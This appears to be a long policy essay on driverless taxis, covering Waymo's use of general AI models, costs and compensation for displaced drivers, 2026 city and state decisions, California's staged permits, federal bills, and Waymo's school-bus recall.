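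Waymo's software does depend somewhat on general AI. In 2024 its engineers published *EMMA*, a research model that adapted Google's general model, Gemini, to turn camera images directly into a driving path. It was too limited to run the cars because it could process only a few images at once and did not use lidar. By December 2025, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo had used Gemini to train the part of its driving system that interprets rare and complicated scenes. Large models then teach smaller ones that run in the car. In February 2026 Waymo also introduced a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds.

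Much of Waymo's system is still specific to driving, including the software that combines data from lidar, radar and cameras. But Waymo also uses general AI models, so driverless cars are no longer a completely separate kind of AI. Waymo would have lacked a useful tool if governments had prevented anyone from building general models, but it could keep using the existing ones if governments stopped frontier development at its present level.

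For a city deciding about driverless cars, the influence in the other direction matters more. Waymo competes with frontier companies for engineers and chips, and its success may attract investors to AI. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous should take even a small effect seriously. Suppose it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and another year of preparation would cut this to 8%. These numbers are invented, but with 8.2 billion people alive, arriving one day sooner would then cost:

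(0.10 − 0.08) × 8.2 billion ÷ 365 ≈ 450,000 expected deaths

If the whole world switched to cars with 80% fewer road deaths, superintelligence arriving two days sooner would cancel the lives saved in a year. But for people who expect superintelligence to cure disease, the same calculation can support speeding up. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day. If superintelligence prevented all of them, and each year of preparation cut the danger by a fifth, then arriving sooner would save more lives than it lost whenever the initial risk was below about 4%.

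There is little reason to think driverless cars bring superintelligence closer. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, much of it for running and expanding a taxi service, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI overall. Useful discoveries also seem to move mainly from general models to cars. Banning the cars might even bring superintelligence sooner, because some of Waymo's engineers would presumably take jobs at frontier AI companies.

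The objection is much stronger for products that run directly on frontier models. In 2025, Microsoft described an earlier version of its diagnostic system as a way of coordinating general models from several companies, including OpenAI. A hospital that paid for such a service would help fund the next frontier model. Even so, refusing useful medicine to slow frontier AI would deprive patients of a great deal. A direct limit on training the most powerful models would slow it more, and would work however the training was funded.

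### Building resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restrictions, would avoid most of this sorting because they think the dangers of AI come mainly from how people use it. They would fund research on how criminals use AI, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents, and help defenders find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Most of these measures would be useful even if their view of AI were wrong.

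They also think sorting by subject is too crude. In insurance or hiring, for example, one program might decide who gets a job while another only turns scanned forms into text. The risks can differ more within a field than between fields, as in the biology case, where the same field includes vaccine design and weapons.

In their view, restrictions could also do harm. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. Computer worms in the 2000s spread in a similar way, through machines that all ran Windows. Society would also be unprepared if the restriction failed. They would fight bioterrorism mainly by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether a terrorist learned from AI or from a book.

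Much of this agrees with differential technology development. Buterin also wants defensive technologies such as better software security and early warning of epidemics. The disagreement is over whether to slow anything down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that dangerous applications already develop slowly. Their evidence is driverless cars, which took more than two decades because companies could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed. That describes Waymo well, but safety limited the pace partly because a crash on a public street is visible and expensive for the company. An AI company running experiments on its own computers faces much less of that pressure.

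Resilience also has limits. Preparation can help a society recover faster from a wave of fraud or a failed power grid, but not from extinction, and defenses may come too late if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a sudden jump is implausible, so they have less need for a plan that would still work if one happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best objection is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who have reasonable objections,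 and most of them have no say in the decision.

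## Who gains, who loses and who decides

A city can gain overall from driverless taxis while some of its residents lose. In a cost-benefit total, a dollar a passenger saves cancels out a dollar a taxi driver no longer earns. Most American political fights over driverless cars in 2026 were about drivers' incomes rather than crash rates.

### When the winners could pay the losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test that underlies most cost-benefit analysis. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. They don't have to pay the compensation. The stricter Pareto test allows only policies that leave nobody worse off, but almost no government policy would pass it.

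Suppose a five-mile taxi ride costs $20. The driver keeps $10, and the other $10 covers the car and the app. A driverless company offers the same ride for $17 and spends $12 to provide it. The reduction in crashes is worth 40 cents a mile, which is close to the estimate from the Insurance Institute's figures. The driver may find other work that pays $7 for the same time, or may find none.

| | Driver finds other work | Driver finds no work |
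|---|---|---|
| Passenger | +$3 | +$3 |
| Driverless company | +$5 | +$5 |
| People spared a crash | +$2 | +$2 |
| Driver | −$3 | −$10 |
| Total | +$7 | $0 |

If the driver finds other work, the passenger and the company gain $10 between them and the driver loses $3. The winners could give the driver $3 and still be $7 ahead, so the policy passes. The $3 is a transfer, because the winners now keep money that used to go to the driver. If the driver finds no other work, another $7 worth of work never gets done. Nobody else gains that $7, so it is a real cost to society. An analyst who treats all lost wages as a transfer therefore assumes that drivers find new work immediately, while one who counts them all as a cost assumes that they never work again.

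The economist Amartya Sen thought the compensation test was either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody is worse off and the policy passes the Pareto test anyway. If they don't, the fact that they could have doesn't help the driver.

The test also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. If a dollar matters three times as much to the driver as to the others, the $3 loss counts as $9, and most of the $7 gain disappears even when the driver finds work.

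Compensation makes the least sense when the loss is a life. People can accept payment for a small added risk of death, but nobody can compensate them after they have died. If superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no one left to compensate.

### Passengers, pedestrians and companies

How passengers and the company share the savings depends on competition. In the example, a company with no rivals could charge $19.50 and keep nearly all the savings. According to Quartz, S&P Global expects driverless rides to cost over 60% less than the $3.25 a mile that a single ride with a human driver costs now, which would put them below $1.30 a mile. But when the price-comparison company Obi checked fares in San Francisco in spring 2025, Waymo's were on average 31% higher than Uber's and 41% higher than Lyft's. Passengers who paid the extra presumably preferred the ride.

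Some passengers gain much more than others from driverless cars. Blind people with service dogs, for example, would have no driver to refuse them. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York said that human drivers sometimes turn them away (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

Pedestrians may gain the most from driverless cars, since Waymo's cars injure far fewer of them per mile than human drivers do and pedestrians pay nothing for this, though they also can't avoid the cars' cameras.

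Uber has interests on both sides. It offers driverless rides in Las Vegas, but in New York it supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which backs a bill to ban driverless taxis statewide, according to Streetsblog Empire State. A ban would protect human drivers from losing work, and it would also protect Uber from competition with Waymo.

### What drivers stand to lose

About 200,000 people worked in the American taxi and ride-hail industry in 2013, and more than 1.2 million did by 2019, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*. Many of them drove part time, so the 2019 figure overstates how many people depended on driving for a living.

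Trucking employs more people and probably pays them better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2024, with median pay of about $57,000. Their combined wages come to roughly $125 billion a year. Driverless trucks have only begun to carry freight on a few routes, and we can't infer much about their safety from Waymo's record on city streets. A city's decision to allow driverless taxis therefore doesn't settle whether a state should allow driverless trucks.

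The essayist in The Argument says that driving for Uber or Lyft isn't a job worth protecting, because it pays far less than the minimum wage after accounting for wear on the car. In a study for the state of Minnesota, the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich (2024) found that the median driver in the Twin Cities area earned $13.63 an hour after expenses, which was below Minneapolis's minimum wage but not far below it. But low pay doesn't show that drivers would lose little if these jobs disappeared. People often take bad jobs because their other options are worse, and driving for Uber or Lyft lets drivers choose their hours.

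There is some evidence that driverless taxis already reduce drivers' pay. Between July 2024 and July 2025, drivers' hourly earnings rose by 1.0% nationally but fell by 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco, all of which have driverless taxis, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. A San Francisco driver making $50,000 a year would lose about $3,450 for the same hours of work.

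Gridwise Analytics (2026), which collects data from drivers, compared five cities that have driverless taxis with the whole country through the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in those cities as nationally. Hourly pay rose nationally but fell in three of the five. Quartz reports that hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco because drivers gave fewer rides, though they earned slightly more per ride.

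These comparisons don't prove that driverless cars caused the losses. Pay also falls when more people start driving, and The Rideshare Guy reports that Uber and Lyft have been cutting bonuses. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix longer than anywhere else, yet pay fell least there in the first comparison, and Quartz doesn't list Phoenix among the cities where base pay fell. Still, one would expect fewer trips per hour if Waymo were taking passengers from human drivers.

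UCLA Anderson Review describes research suggesting that driverless cars needn't hurt human drivers who work for the same ride-hail company, and might even help them, depending on how the company assigns rides. But where Waymo takes bookings through its own app, it has no human drivers to keep satisfied.

Uber's arrival is the nearest precedent for how driverless cars might affect taxi drivers. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey (2018) found that it cut the earnings of employed taxi drivers by about 10% without reducing the number of jobs. Driverless cars could reduce both earnings and jobs. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called driverless cars "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all" (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

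The threat to most drivers isn't immediate. S&P Global expects driverless cars to provide about 10% of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and to match human drivers' share around 2041. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 8% by 2030, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*. If total trips stayed the same, 10% of them would equal the work of about 120,000 of the 1.2 million drivers. Cheaper rides would attract more passengers, so the loss could be smaller.

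How much those drivers lose depends on what they do next. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling companies still earned about 25% less several years later. Most ride-hail drivers would probably lose less, because they haven't built up seniority. Someone who borrowed heavily to buy a New York taxi license could lose much more.

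The essayist argues that washing machines also took jobs, and that drivers could find other work because unemployment was low. That was a fair argument in 2025, but it depends on other jobs being available. If AI also replaces people in warehouses and call centers, displaced drivers will have fewer jobs to move into, and more of their lost wages will be a real cost.

### Four decisions in 2026

In January, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting companies run pilot programs for driverless cars outside New York City. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part. She withdrew the plan on February 19. Her spokesman said "the support was not there to advance this proposal", according to TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. Waymo said it was disappointed and would work with the legislature.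 The Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, celebrated.

New York City then let Waymo's eight-car pilot expire on March 31, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not seem eager to revive it, according to Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames politics rather than technology.

In July, a team at Hunter College led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The corrected version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than those vehicles and 87% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The comparison with professional drivers is useful because they crash less than other people. But Waymo did its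 driving in other cities, so the figures can't show how its cars would do in Manhattan.

Schwartz told Nessen that he expects driverless cars to become clearly safer than professional drivers. He still worries that they will flood the streets as Uber's cars did, and that if ten companies compete in New York, some won't obey speed limits as carefully as Waymo does.

In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey's office planned to use an economic development bill to let companies such as Waymo operate. It dropped the plan in the spring after the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, met labor leaders, including some from a union that represents over 70,000 app-based drivers. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the drivers with the reversal, drawing on reporting by the Boston Globe. Paley said only that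 the state was listening to everyone and "finding a thoughtful path forward together". Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard, called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

On October 1, the Minneapolis city council approved an ordinance requiring every driverless taxi to carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the controls and pay of at least the minimum wage. Waymo called the requirement a "de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". Mayor Jacob Frey agreed that it amounted to a ban and vetoed it. The council's 7–5 vote to override him on October 15 fell two votes short of the nine it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) and CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* (2026). Council member Robin Wonsley promised to keep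 working for rules that put workers and local government in control.

Waymo's description was accurate in practice. At Minneapolis's minimum wage of about $16 an hour, the monitor would cost over $1 a mile in a taxi averaging 15 mph. That is more than the estimated safety benefit, and it would remove the main reason to run a driverless service. A monitor might make the cars safer during a company's first Minnesota winter, but the council's supporters mainly defended the rule as a way to save thousands of jobs.

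Washington, D.C., had the most detailed plan. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, introduced a bill in May and heard from more than 80 people and organizations in a ten-hour hearing in July. His revised version would have limited each company to 200 cars and the whole city to 800. Companies would have paid 7.5 cents a mile, partly to retrain displaced drivers, and ride-hail drivers would have gained the right to form unions. The committee killed the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

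Job losses and public safety both came up in the debate over the bill, according to Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. Janeese Lewis George, a council member who was then expected to become mayor, had written in October that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and that it would be irresponsible to rush, as quoted by Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*. Her complaint about rushing is hard to accept, because even if the bill had passed this year, paid rides would probably not have started before 2028, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. Her point about jobs is better, since nobody knows how many other jobs AI will have taken by then.

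According to an essay in The Argument, city councils should stand up to the "narrow interest groups" that oppose driverless cars. Professional drivers have a political advantage because each could lose thousands of dollars a year, so they turn up to hearings, while the people who would be spared a crash don't know it in advance. But Waymo is also a narrow interest group. It spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, and it funds a new organization there whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department.

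The unions also have a reasonable argument for blocking the cars. Companies don't have to compensate anyone once they have permission to operate, so drivers have the most bargaining power before a city grants it. The D.C. vote is some evidence that the fight isn't only about bargaining, because opponents there defeated a bill that offered drivers money and union rights, although it didn't offer much money.

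### What the public thinks

Most Americans aren't keen on driverless cars. In a September 2025 poll by The Argument, 28% said their own city or town should allow them and 41% said it should ban them. The cars were somewhat more popular with liberals, younger people and the more educated, but no group had a majority in favor. People who wanted a ban mostly cited concerns about safety and trust. In a Pew Research Center poll in February 2026, 71% said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in one, according to Rogelberg.

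The two polls measure different things, since someone who would never ride in a driverless car may still be happy to let other people do so. Few respondents were answering from experience. Only 5% of Americans told Pew they had ridden in a driverless car.

Support is higher where the cars operate. The Argument found more support in the West. In San Francisco, the political group GrowSF found that support had risen from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Neither GrowSF's backing from the technology industry nor any unusual openness to new technology in San Francisco easily explains a 23-point rise within the same city. People probably became less afraid as they got used to the cars, though Cruise's departure may also have contributed.

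A town that waits for most voters to support driverless cars before allowing them may never get that support, because people seem to change their minds mainly after the cars arrive. A small pilot is one way around this problem. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had hoped that launching elsewhere in New York State would help the company "grow more fans" before it reached New York City.

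### Why people want machines to be safer than drivers

Many people would reject a driverless car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for human-driven cars and others for driverless ones. The researchers calculated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, so they meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

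Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and attributed the demand for very safe driverless cars to two biases. People distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform better. They also think they drive better than average, so they may expect to be less safe in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

The second belief is partly reasonable, because most drivers can be safer than average. Suppose ten drivers have ten crashes between them in a decade, and one reckless driver has five of those. The other nine average about 0.56 crashes each, well below the group average of one. A careful, sober person is therefore right to want a driverless car to be safer than the average driver. Waymo's cars would probably still meet that standard. Even if drunk or distracted drivers had caused half of the human serious-injury crashes,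 and those were left out, Waymo's cars would still have far fewer.

People also accept more risk when they choose it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from ones that others impose on them. That explains some of drivers' reluctance to switch to driverless cars, because they would give up control. It is a weaker reason for reluctance among taxi passengers, who never had control, or pedestrians, who didn't agree to human drivers either.

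Who can be held responsible for a death also matters. When a drunk driver kills somebody, the police can arrest the driver. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors charged the human monitor rather than the company. When a car has no driver or monitor, families may fear that no one will answer for a death. This fear is reasonable, but better laws can address it without requiring the cars to be safer. The D.C. bill would have treated the company as the driver and barred it from forcing passengers into private arbitration.

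Some of the extra blame looks like bias. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* that people hold a driverless-car company more liable than a human driver even when the other vehicle caused the crash. A driverless car stands out, so people imagine what it could have done differently. They could easily react this way to the two deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, though neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault.

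The best reason for demanding more from driverless cars than from human drivers is that the cars can all fail at once. Schwartz recently cowrote a novel in which terrorists hijack driverless cars and kill thousands of people. Nobody could take over thousands of human drivers at once, and a good average crash rate doesn't rule out such an attack. Cities could reasonably ask for evidence of how the cars cope with hacking and power cuts in addition to the crash figures, because requiring an even lower crash rate wouldn't help with either.

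### Ways to compensate drivers

The D.C. bill shows how much retraining a realistic levy would fund. If 800 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 40 million miles, and 7.5 cents a mile would raise $3 million. After administrative costs, half would go to public transit. For the first three years, a quarter would go to retraining drivers and a quarter to transport for disabled people. Retraining would get at most $750,000 a year, plus a little from permit fees. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year, the taxis would replace about 1,000 drivers, leaving about $750 a year to retrain each one.

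At 40 cents a mile, avoiding crashes would be worth about $16 million a year, or $16,000 for each displaced driver. The winners could pay far more than the bill would have charged. But most of that gain goes to people who avoid injuries, and to their insurers, rather than to Waymo. A levy large enough to compensate drivers fully might keep the company out, which is a good argument for paying part of the compensation from general taxes.

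Governments have used levies like this before. When Massachusetts legalized ride-hailing in 2016, it charged companies 20 cents a trip and set aside 5 cents of that for the taxi industry. The Australian state of Victoria put a A$1 levy on every taxi and ride-hail trip and paid taxi license owners A$100,000 for their first license and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. Many owners considered this too little and joined a lawsuit against Uber, which settled for nearly A$272 million in 2024. A small charge can therefore pay for substantial compensation, but Victoria's payments went to owners of taxi licenses, which ride-hail drivers usually don't have.

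The evidence on retraining is mixed. For decades the US government paid to train workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. An official evaluation by the research company Mathematica (2012) found that people in the program earned less after four years than similar workers outside it, partly because they had spent time in training. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used a better method. It compared similar workers who got help or didn't largely by luck, because some government investigators approved more applications than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. So good retraining can help, but it would probably cost far more than $750 a person. The D.C. bill would also have trained drivers for jobs in the driverless-car industry, which may not need many of them.

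Phased entry, in which a city lets driverless fleets grow slowly, avoids some job losses and so reduces the need for compensation. Jonathan Hall and Alan Krueger found in a 2015 study for Uber that roughly half of its new drivers had stopped driving for the company within a year. With turnover that high, much of the reduction in drivers can come from fewer people starting. But slow growth also means more crashes, because fewer miles are driverless. It does less for people who have driven taxis for 20 years, so it would make sense to give them most of the compensation.

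Requiring a human monitor in every driverless car is a much more expensive way to help drivers. Companies would pay people to sit in cars that don't need them when they could be doing something useful, and only the people hired would benefit. A city that wanted to give drivers the same amount could tax each mile and send them the money. Some drivers would prefer a job to a check, and a later council could divert money from a fund more easily than it could repeal a rule on monitors. But a tax as high as the monitor's wages would keep driverless taxis out as effectively as the rule would, so any workable payment has to be smaller.

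Union rights could matter more than the levy. Independent contractors generally can't bargain collectively under federal law, but the D.C. bill would have allowed ride-hail drivers to do so. A union could negotiate over pay and how fast the fleet grows. It could also fight any later attempt to raise the 800-car limit, as the drivers' union fought the permit in Massachusetts.

### City, state or nation

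Federal regulators traditionally oversee vehicles and states license drivers, but a driverless car is both a vehicle and a driver. Waymo wants "a statewide framework" in New York. Companies prefer statewide rules because they would otherwise have to win over each council separately, and a taxi service is much less useful if it has to stop at the city line. Frey also wanted Minneapolis to follow the state's lead, although Minnesota had no law on driverless cars.

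The best argument for local control is that congestion, blocked fire engines and lost driving jobs mostly affect the city where the cars operate. If the city refuses the cars, the lost safety benefit also falls mostly on its residents. The council in St. Paul, next to Minneapolis, asked its planning commission in October to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection. Under Hochul's plan, Buffalo could have accepted driverless taxis without forcing them on any other city.

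Desai objected that one city's decision affects other cities. She expected upstate drivers to come to New York City and compete for fares if they lost their work. She is probably right about some of them, but Rochester is more than 300 miles from Manhattan, and many drivers have families and homes there. A stronger objection is that a city council has little ability to judge software, while a state or federal agency can study crashes from every city at once, as the Insurance Institute did.

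State control can also cause problems, because it can leave local officials unable to restrict the cars. In August 2023 California regulators let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco despite objections from city officials, who had complained that the cars blocked fire crews. Texas has prevented its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. When Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to keep them off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, and the district couldn't make it comply.

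A sensible division would have federal and state agencies decide whether the cars are safe enough, and let cities decide where they stop, how many there are and when they must stay away from a school or a fire. Cities could abuse the power to limit numbers by setting a limit that is nearly a ban, such as ten cars. Bills in Congress that would override local rules could prevent that, but they might also take away a city's power to deal with problems such as the one in Austin.

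Frontier AI leaves much less room for local choice than driverless cars do. Boston can refuse driverless taxis and mostly keep out their benefits and harms, but it can't protect itself from a dangerous model that a company trains in another state. If the danger is as widespread as the people who fear it believe, the decision has to be at least national, and probably international.

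## Policy tools for speeding up and slowing down

A government can decide what a company must show before expanding its work, what officials will monitor afterward, and what would make them stop the company. It can use these conditions to bring in driverless cars sooner without admitting thousands at once, or to address its fears about frontier AI without banning it.

### How California grants permission in stages

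In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers.

| Permit | What the company must show | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a driver | Trained test drivers, earlier tests off public roads, and the means to pay $5 million in claims | Test with a person at the wheel |
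| DMV: testing without a driver | Where and in what conditions the cars can drive, a working link to remote staff, and instructions for police and firefighters | Test with nobody at the wheel, without charging anyone |
| DMV: deployment | Test results, a crash data recorder, and evidence that the cars obey traffic law and won't drive themselves outside their approved conditions | Run the cars as a business |
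| Utilities Commission: passenger service | The matching DMV permit and, for paid driverless rides, a passenger safety plan | Carry passengers, first free and later for a fare |

Waymo got California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco almost five years later, in August 2023. Each DMV permit also limits the places, speeds and weather in which the cars may drive, so the state can allow a company's cars on city streets but not on freeways.

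Driverless car companies have to report their crashes, and companies that carry passengers also have to report trips and miles. Until July 2026, a California police officer who stopped an empty car had no driver to ticket. Since then, officers have been able to give the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law.

The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it thinks the cars pose an unreasonable risk or the company has misrepresented their safety. It can also take milder steps. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. It suspended the company's driverless permits two months later, after another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Milder steps are useful because officials who can only ban a service may wait too long to act.

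The early stages can't show that the cars are safe, though. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would expect about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance:

Chance of no injury crash = e^(−0.19) ≈ 83%

Even a fleet five times as dangerous would have a clean record 39% of the time, so the state has to rely on the company's other tests at first. It learns the real crash rate only as the fleet grows. The main value of a pilot is that its stages limit how many people a dangerous fleet could hurt in the meantime.

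### Federal exemptions and the bills in Congress

The federal government has no such stages. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in later if it finds a defect. None of those standards covers how well software drives. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the company needed no federal permission to remove the driver.

A company that also wants to remove the controls needs permission, because many standards are written for vehicles with a driver. For example, they require wipers and defrosters to keep the driver's view clear. In the first half of 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping several of these requirements, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Meanwhile, a company can apply for a temporary exemption if its vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards and the exemption is in the public interest.

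An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and a House proposal would raise the limit to 90,000. If each vehicle were a taxi driven 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 of them would drive 125 million miles, less than Waymo drives now. A fleet of 90,000 would drive 4.5 billion miles, or about 0.14% of American driving. With 80% fewer deaths per mile, it would save about 40 lives a year. The higher limit would make a factory for such vehicles much easier to justify, but it would take years to have much effect on road deaths.

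A higher limit also doesn't help a company if NHTSA never decides its application. General Motors asked in 2022 for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a taxi with no steering wheel, and abandoned the vehicle in 2024 with the request still undecided. Zoox applied in September 2025. Covington reports that disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the request and labor unions criticized it, and that NHTSA still hadn't decided by the middle of 2026. Another House bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would give the agency one year to decide each application, which might help as much as the higher limit.

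The most ambitious bill is the House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Its January draft would bar companies from selling a driverless system without a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would have to describe its sensors and backup systems, the conditions in which the car can drive, and how engineers looked for hazards. It would also have to explain how the car detects pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys local traffic law, and stops safely when it can't continue. Cars designed only for driverless use could then omit manual controls, provided passengers had a way to make the car stop and let them out.

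This would be a real improvement on having no federal standard for driving software, but the draft leaves a lot to the company, which would write the safety case, choose its own criteria for passing, and hand the document over only if the government asked. The draft also makes some of the most useful parts optional, including how the company checks software updates before release and watches for problems afterward.

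The bill would also create a national database of driverless crashes. The draft covers any crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or leads to a police report or a tow. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone wouldn't meet that definition.

The draft bill would override state rules on how driverless cars are designed and perform. Companies want this because they would otherwise face up to 50 sets of rules. Under the bill, the cars would still be expected to obey local traffic laws, so a state could presumably keep requiring them to stop for school buses. It is less clear whether the bill would override California's permits, because they require a company to show that its cars perform well. The bill gives the Department of Transportation until September 2027 to write the safety-case standard.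 If the override took effect first, California might lose its staged permits before a tested federal system could replace them.

Driverless trucks come under a separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which is a five-year, $580 billion transportation package. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes its rules. Despite the title, only a House committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. The bill sets a clearer test than the SELF DRIVE draft because a company's safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

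The truck bill would also require a human to ride along when a truck carried hazardous materials or when the vehicle was a school bus. Remote drivers would have to work in the United States and hold the right license, and their hours of monitoring would count toward the legal limit on driving time. Grants would help train drivers and mechanics. States would have less power over truck safety than over taxis, since federal law already overrides many of their rules. Several states are writing their own rules anyway, amid public opposition and lawsuits, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

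Neither bill was law in early December 2026. When Peters and colleagues wrote in June, the parties on the committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act hadn't agreed on it. The full House had not debated or voted on the BUILD America 250 Act, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought it unlikely to do so before the new Congress meets in January. Both bills will expire then, and members would have to reintroduce them. Congress has instead extended the existing transportation law until December 11, according to the public transit industry association's notice *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (APTA, 2026).

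The truck rules could easily return. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the House transportation committee, wants to start from the old bill. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that groups that consider the old bill bad for safety and transit have petitioned for a different one, but that Larsen has given them little encouragement.

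The Transportation Department can do some of this without Congress. In July 2026 it was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September it announced a new strategy for the vehicles and promised to move "at the speed of Trump", Guthrie reported in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* (2026). A United Nations forum approved a global regulation for driverless vehicles in June with American support, but Covington notes that the regulation would have no force in the United States unless NHTSA wrote its own rule.

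### Waymo and the school buses

The federal system relies on finding faults after the cars are on the road. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of how well that works.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. In August 2025 the company released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. The software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The first known case was on September 22. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing buses more often. They found the cause and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. When Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, it knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

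In some ways this went very well. Owners of ordinary cars can ignore a recall notice for years, but Waymo owns its fleet and fixed all of it in 12 days. Waymo also found the cause within weeks through its own monitoring.

Federal crash reporting didn't reveal the fault, however, because nobody had crashed. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. A compulsory crash report did prompt the agency's investigation of the Waymo that hit a child near a school, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). If regulators collect only crash reports, they will learn about some dangerous driving behavior only after somebody gets hurt.

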